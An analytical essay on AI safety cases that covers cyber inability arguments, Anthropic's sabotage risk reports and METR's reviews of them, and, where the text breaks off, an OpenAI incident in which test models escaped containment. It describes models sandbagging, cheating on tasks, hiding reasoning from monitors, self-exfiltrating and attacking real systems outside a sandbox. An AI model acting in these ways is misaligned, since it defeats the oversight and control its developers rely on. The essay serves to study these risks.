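In late 2024, the developer of a leading AI model could plausibly argue that the model was too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its newest model could break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers published results throughout this period, so we can follow this inability argument from its first full statement until a leading developer gave it up.

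### The 2024 template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out the full argument as a template for developers to fill in for their own models. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They chose an inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers were already relying on such arguments, often without stating them.

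The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template connects this claim to test scores in six steps:

1. Divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, list *risk models*, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the AI helps a data analyst with no security training to find and exploit flaws in the computers of a power or water company.
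3. Concentrate on the easiest risk models. A system that can't help with the least demanding attacks probably can't help with harder ones.
4. Choose *proxy tasks*, which are safe exercises that need the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, where the player has to get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
5. Set a pass mark. In the example, the analyst using the AI must do worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.
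6. Run the tests, and show that they brought out the system's full ability.

If the system scores below the pass mark, the developer concludes that it can't raise the analyst to an apprentice's level, so it can't help with the easiest attacks, and so it probably can't help with the harder ones either.

Step 3 depends on AI finding the same tasks difficult as people do. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard. Step 4 gives a developer eager to release its model a reason to pick tasks the model fails.

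Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring to deal with novel attacks. The developer is to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that harm might come faster than the developer could respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

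The template covers people who use AI to attack. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later work might consider AI systems that attack on their own, but wrote that such abilities "remain speculative at this stage".

### From 1.7 steps to a complete attack

The argument was easy to make in early 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI grades its capture-the-flag tasks by skill levels much like the template's. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

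Capture-the-flag tasks test skills separately, but a real attack can take dozens of steps. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts inside a small, weakly defended company network and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

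Each attempt has a budget of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, gives the early results, and AISI published the others in April and May 2026:

| Model | Token budget | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
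| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average, finishing 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |

AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon*, here the length of cyber task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use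 those tasks to measure the limit of its ability.

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI spent five months preparing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that a model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

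AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both are within the $1,000 budget that the 2024 template gives its untrained attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so such an attacker couldn't get this result just by paying for it. But that makes this the right test of an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards.

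The attack was also easier than a real one might be because the network had no human defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

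### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. In November 2025, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High, but expected models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex.

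These verdicts were inability arguments. OpenAI tested models on professional capture-the-flag challenges, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and its own cyber range. It considered good results on all three necessary for a model to be High, so a model that fell short on any of them could not be High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, reports that the model solved 12 of 15 range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High, which ended the inability argument. It therefore treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards, though it did not regard the results as proof that the model was High, because real targets have defences that the tests lacked.

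The argument may have been fragile for some time. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it was not consistent enough. On the web benchmark, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87 per cent and its successor 90 per cent. If this benchmark was decisive, the verdict depended on a difference of three percentage points.

Some evidence still supported an inability argument. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of longer attacks from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High label as a conservative choice. A developer could not have relied on the benchmark result for long, however, because later models scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 59 per cent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

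A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. This time OpenAI had direct evidence, because Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

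Irregular also found a large improvement. Of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's verdict, although the two companies may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". The disagreement matters little for a claim of inability, which Astra's 86 successes on real products already refute.

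Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a more sceptical response to such results. GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is a good reason not to equate test scores with damage. But it doesn't restore the inability argument, because OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented a catastrophe, or attackers may not have made full use of the model.

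### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model that completes an attack in a test can do at least that much, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test did not bring it out. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in industrial settings. A later version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

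Repeating a test only helps if the test can reveal the ability in the first place. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model can carry out some attack, and that a model with the ability would succeed in 30 per cent of attempts. If it fails ten times in a row, the chance that it has the ability falls to

0.7¹⁰ / (0.7¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.03.

Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that something about the setup would make even a capable model fail every time. A capable model then fails all ten attempts with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.22. After ten failures, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.22/1.22, or about 18 per cent. More attempts cannot bring that chance below 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent, so the testers have to improve the setup to get it any lower.

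One such fault is a token budget that is too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the same change increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

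An attacker needs only money, not special skill, to use a larger token budget. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI's measurements for models from the past year imply a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the small budget and 40 to 50 days at the large one.

More computing power doesn't help with everything. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a score that has stopped rising is ambiguous, because extra computing power may be no use for the task, or the test may not let the model use it well.

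The model may also fail on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its own use. This finding doesn't show that the model hid any cyber ability. A model may also fail a test by refusing to do it, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

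Finally, the test may leave out a tool that a real attacker would have, so AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of runs in which models used that access to act against real people and systems outside the test. AISI then tightened its controls, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. As models become more capable, testing them with everything an attacker would have becomes riskier, and a model's failure in a safer test becomes weaker evidence that it couldn't carry out a real attack.

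Passed tests can also mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. This kind of error is easier to correct, because testers can examine how a model succeeded and try it on new tasks.

### How long the argument lasted and what margin it needed

Counting from the template's publication in November 2024, the argument lasted about 15 months if it ended with OpenAI's first High designation in February 2026, about 17 if it ended when a model first completed The Last Ones, and about 22 if it ended when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The first endpoint seems the fairest, since that is when a leading developer stopped claiming that its best model was too weak. These figures describe the argument for the best models of the day, and an older model's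 status did not change when a newer one was designated High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not designated High when its successor was.

The template recommends cautious pass marks to allow for abilities that the tests miss. A developer that wants one safety case to cover its new models for some time also has to allow for progress. If time horizons double every d months and the safety case has to last T months, then today's time horizon must be below the dangerous level by a factor of at least

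2^(T/d).

| Period the safety case covers | Margin if horizons double every 8 months | Margin if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 15 months | 3.7 times | 13.5 times |

A margin runs out early if the assumed doubling time is too long. Suppose a developer had assumed a doubling time of 8 months and left a 3.7-fold margin to cover 15 months. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, the margin would have lasted less than nine months.

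The developer also has to allow for the fact that a test with a small token budget can understate what a model can do. In AISI's measurements, a larger budget made the best models' time horizons about seven times as long. Time horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every 8 months, and 8-fold if they double every 4 months. A safety case that covers a year and relies on tests at the smaller budget therefore needs a margin of about 20-fold (7 × 2.8) in the first case and 56-fold (7 × 8) in the second.

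For example, suppose the developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably complete a 20-hour attack like The Last Ones. At the small budget, the model's time horizon today would have to be at most about an hour, or about 21 minutes with the faster doubling time. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes, just under the stricter limit. The best models of mid-2026 exceed both limits, with time horizons of about 2 hours.

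These margins are rough. AISI's estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI cautions that its trend is not a prediction. A developer could avoid the largest margins by testing with bigger budgets and renewing the safety case every three months, but it would have to be prepared for the inability argument to fail at any renewal.

### What the argument offers while it holds

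A valid inability argument requires no trust in the model and no working safeguard. Once OpenAI could no longer make this argument, it had to monitor conversations, restrict some users' access and train its models to refuse harmful requests. These measures sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

OpenAI still relies on limited capability where it can. One safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. OpenAI also ruled out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, defined as matching a good mid-career research engineer, because the model did not do well enough on tests of research work. So a developer can still make an inability argument for one kind of harm after losing it for another.

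The argument matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't withdraw them or reliably monitor how people use them, so they have few other safeguards once a model can do serious harm. In 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on its cyber tests, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models from 2025. If the argument stopped holding for the leading models in February 2026, a gap of 4 to 7 months means it stopped holding for the best open-weight models between June and September.

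## Anthropic's misalignment risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that its models might do serious harm on their own initiative, for example by sabotaging research into the safety of later models. This risk is different from misuse, in which a model helps a person do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The reports cover models from Claude Opus 4 to one that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. The first report relied heavily on the models' limited abilities. As the models improved, Anthropic had to rely more on evidence that they behaved well and on safeguards.

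### The pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic wrote its first report for practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models, required an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain capability threshold. The case had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. No model had passed the capability threshold, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried the exercise on Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, using evidence from summer 2025. They called it a risk report, not a safety case, because it described the existing risk without arguing that the risk met a standard set in advance.

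The report is about *sabotage*, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considers nine routes. A model might do safety research badly on purpose, hide flaws in code for a later model to use, corrupt the data that later models learn from, or escape from the company's control. Anthropic made three general claims that apply to all nine:

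- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two claims are about inability, and the third is that the model is trustworthy. Anthropic considered safeguards when it assessed each route separately. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The evidence was strongly reassuring about routes that need long, reliable work without detection, and less so about others. The conclusion extended to Opus 4.1, but Anthropic (2025) noted that it did not extend to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The report was therefore partly out of date when it appeared.

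Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to check its reasoning. METR saw unredacted drafts, an internal review and samples of test data, and questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and in interviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the overall conclusion and the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable, and mostly accepts the other two claims.

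METR's main objection was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive motive would probably leave signs of it. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, particularly if training had put pressure on what it wrote. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, so its agreement that the model was trustworthy also depended on the model being weak.

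The reviewers also disagreed with Anthropic about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 had little reason to pretend to be weak, because its unreliability limited how widely the company used it and what it could access. METR replied that a misaligned model might hide its strength to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

METR's review led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of which were new.

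### Opus 4.6 and the problem of hidden goals

In February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. The claim about tens of minutes had gone, and it would have been hard to defend for a model that could spend ten hours training a small AI system by itself. Anthropic now made four general claims:

- Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals.
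- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place.

Evidence about the model's motives was now the main evidence. Inability supported it, because the tests show little if the model could have faked the results. The last claim relies on both inability and control, since it holds only with safeguards in place.

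METR reviewed this version, dated 11 February, and a revised one from 3 March. It again saw the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and accepted three of the four claims. It was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from the tests.

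One reason was *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises that it is being tested. METR expected models to notice that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. It also knew of minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the tests had missed, and it thought there might be more. METR accepted that the tests had found no dangerous goals, but this is reassuring only as far as we can be confident that the model couldn't have hidden them.

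METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. *Safety Cases* recommends using training to draw out a model's full ability, but Anthropic didn't do this when it measured how well the model could conceal things. Anthropic also didn't say how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

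Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment on concealment was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about concealment but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed mistakes.

METR said it would have been less confident in the low rating if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it is available only after a company has decided to release a model. It is also weaker evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would wait for a good opportunity.

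The reviewers thought Anthropic had left out that its assessment could fail if another major AI developer started using Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards. Claude might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic. A control argument about the use of Claude inside Anthropic doesn't cover its use by a customer. RobotCorp had the same problem with Google DeepMind's safety case.

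### From a promise to pause to regular reports

Also in February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3. The old policy committed the company to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Instead, Anthropic would publish a report on the overall risk every three to six months and a plan for improving safety, which it could revise. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, would have to approve big advances in capability.

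Under the old promise, the company had to stop if its safety argument failed. In a risk report, the company says how large it thinks the risk is and remains free to decide what to do about it. Bowman and colleagues had already moved in this direction in the pilot, where they described a level of risk without claiming that it was acceptable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Readers therefore have to trust the company. He noted that Anthropic had promised only to "work towards a practice of" getting full outside reviews of its reports. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The forecaster Peter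 Wildeford argued that if Anthropic doesn't meet the rules it proposes for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026, in a reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also described a broader strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone, and has far more influence if its models are among the best. On that view, a company that stops alone gives up much of its influence. The notes to Bostrom's chapter on capability control describe a similar problem, that a careless developer can overtake one that restrains its own systems. Amodei added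 that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety, such as waiting until June 2026 to make its Mythos-class models generally available, although it had them in February.

Flexibility lets a company relax a rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient. By the time of its August 2026 report, Anthropic had revised two of the policy's capability thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to change or avoid applying a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act cautiously if an obviously dangerous model falls short of one. He thinks the company has made mostly good decisions so far, but he would like it to honour thresholds even when they seem wrong, because people easily find reasons for an exception when they are in a hurry to release something.

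The reports also have the advantage of disclosing mistakes that Anthropic could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind for this reason. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security during the development of Mythos Preview. It judged these errors tolerable for that model, but not for much more capable ones. It rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low.

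### The August 2026 argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

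For this report, Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, not of a model as a whole. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Under this definition, the same model may be misaligned in one situation and not in another, and honest mistakes don't count as misalignment.

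Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds:

- **Known misalignment** is misbehaviour that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as a tendency to cheat on some tasks.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would appear across a wide range of situations, so tests or training would probably reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for the tests to miss.

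For the unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of its main routes to catastrophe. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds:

risk = Σ P(misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

This is true by definition, so the argument depends on the claims about each term. The first two terms are mostly matters of trustworthiness, and the last is a matter of control:

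| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the model | Claim about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic relies most on trustworthiness for pervasive misalignment, where it expects the least from its safeguards. It relies more on control for context-dependent misalignment, where it is less sure that the model is trustworthy. Anthropic supports every row with an inability claim, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the abilities a model would need to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that it has considered the important routes to catastrophe, and that there is little risk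 of someone deliberately making a model misaligned, for instance by tampering with its training data.

### The inability claim

In 2026, Anthropic argued only that its models were bad at working in secret, a much narrower claim than its 2025 argument that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks of any kind. According to Mowshowitz, the models did badly on tests of reasoning without writing, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. He thought the claim was probably true for now, but would become less so.

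This inability claim depends on oversight, as does the stealth argument that Barrett and colleagues examined, because a model needs to be covert only if someone is watching. Mowshowitz similarly asked what happens where nobody monitors a model's written reasoning, or where the model can work out that nobody does.

The evidence from written reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out the parts that look bad. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". METR had raised the same concern about Opus 4.

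Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take unknown pervasive misalignment, and count one catastrophe as a harm of 1. Suppose that if the inability claim is true, the chance of such misalignment is 0.001 and the safeguards would fail half the time. The risk is then

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

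If the inability claim is false, the clean test results mean less, so the chance of misalignment rises, say to 0.005. The model is also better at getting past the safeguards, which now fail 90 per cent of the time. The risk becomes

0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the inability claim is false. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0045 = 0.0009.

A 10 per cent doubt about one claim nearly doubles the risk, even though that claim is probably true.

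### The trustworthiness claims

Anthropic uses four weaker claims to support its claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong suggest that pervasive misalignment is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic also thinks that the training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment, and that the models are unlikely to have it given their test results.

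Four such claims can together support "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent, but they may be less independent than they look. The record of earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and it would have looked for it with many of the same methods it uses to test new models. If models often recognise tests, both the record of earlier models and the test results for new ones are weaker evidence.

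Mowshowitz accepted the overall claim, reasoning that Anthropic would probably have noticed a problem that appeared nearly everywhere. He was more worried that the company could unintentionally train its models towards whatever its tests measure. Anthropic had a copy of Claude review the risk assessment, and it raised the same concern.

The argument that context-dependent misalignment would cause little harm is weaker. Mowshowitz thought it rested mostly on Anthropic's experience, though he believed the conclusion. He doubted that narrow misalignment was much safer than pervasive misalignment, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a chance to gain a great deal. A scheming model could fit that description, so misalignment that appears rarely isn't necessarily less dangerous.

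### The control claims

Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards varies with the type of harm. For most reversible harm that could begin inside the company, it argues that a model would have to think about its plan so often that monitoring would probably catch it doing so at least once. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so a dangerous plan might not stand out. Anthropic makes a separate claim about models that do safety research slightly badly across many tasks. Mowshowitz agreed that the company would probably catch a model doing this consciously, but not one that lacked motivation.

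A model could do irreversible harm in two ways, by copying itself out of Anthropic's control or by keeping unauthorised copies of itself running inside the company. Anthropic expects to detect and limit both. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and saw no reason to assume the damage would be limited if Model 2 escaped. Anthropic considers a catastrophe from customers' use less likely than one from its own use, but says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent it.

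Much of this argument depends on monitoring, so its coverage matters. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2026 filing with the US financial regulator that its monitoring did not cover every internal and external deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. Mowshowitz found that the August report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. METR (2026) had a researcher test the monitoring from inside Anthropic and concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat.

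Monitoring can also fail when a model makes no attempt to defeat it. Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, and Anthropic discovered this only when it searched old transcripts after similar events at OpenAI. It found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. The incidents are consistent with the claim that Claude's covert capabilities are weak, but they count against the assumption that Anthropic will notice what Claude does openly.

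Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the claim that Anthropic had considered enough routes to catastrophe. The August report covers eight, much the same as the pilot's nine. He argued that if a company designs its safeguards around eight routes, success against those eight is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a route it didn't foresee. He also criticised the decision to leave out honest mistakes. A careless agent could corrupt a training run and do as much damage to safety research as a saboteur, and he thought recent events at OpenAI had shown this was a realistic danger.

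### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk as very low since the pilot. In June 2026, the summary of the report that accompanied Mythos 5 briefly listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the document. The August report was the first to raise the rating on purpose.

Anthropic still thought its claims together implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and pointed out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen a lower one, since it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

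The report lists four ways in which the assessment could be wrong:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Three of these are doubts about whether Anthropic's tests can detect what they are meant to detect. METR had raised two of them, about concealment and evaluation awareness, in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. Model 2 is also harder to assess because it will never have the weeks of uneventful public use that made METR more confident about Opus 4.6.

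The new policy didn't require Anthropic to pause after a worse rating. The company said it had no plans to release Model 2, but Axios reported that it was not slowing development in general. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended some security tests and some of its riskier training environments.

### METR's third review

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published. METR reviewed the part on misalignment and published its review in October. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

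METR had less information this time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

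In the earlier reviews, METR learned of the faults in the concealment experiment through private correspondence with Anthropic, and it dropped or softened several objections because of further information Anthropic provided. A review based on the report alone can find weak reasoning, but it is much less likely to find a faulty experiment. METR later got less access, even though outsiders needed more because Anthropic's argument had come to depend more on its own tests and monitoring.

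This may have been temporary. Anthropic has since announced that independent evaluators will have more access, and METR expects different terms in future. METR has already used much deeper access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, so the public can't check the whole argument.

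A faster pace also makes each risk report go out of date sooner. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, and the next one could come as late as February 2027. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much in a six-month gap between reports as they once did in a year.

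## OpenAI's containment before and after the Hugging Face incident

A larger security incident at OpenAI brought to light the ones that Anthropic cited when it raised its risk rating. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI was relying on containment to keep models with strong attack skills from doing harm, so the incident was an unplanned test of that strategy.

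### The July incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training:

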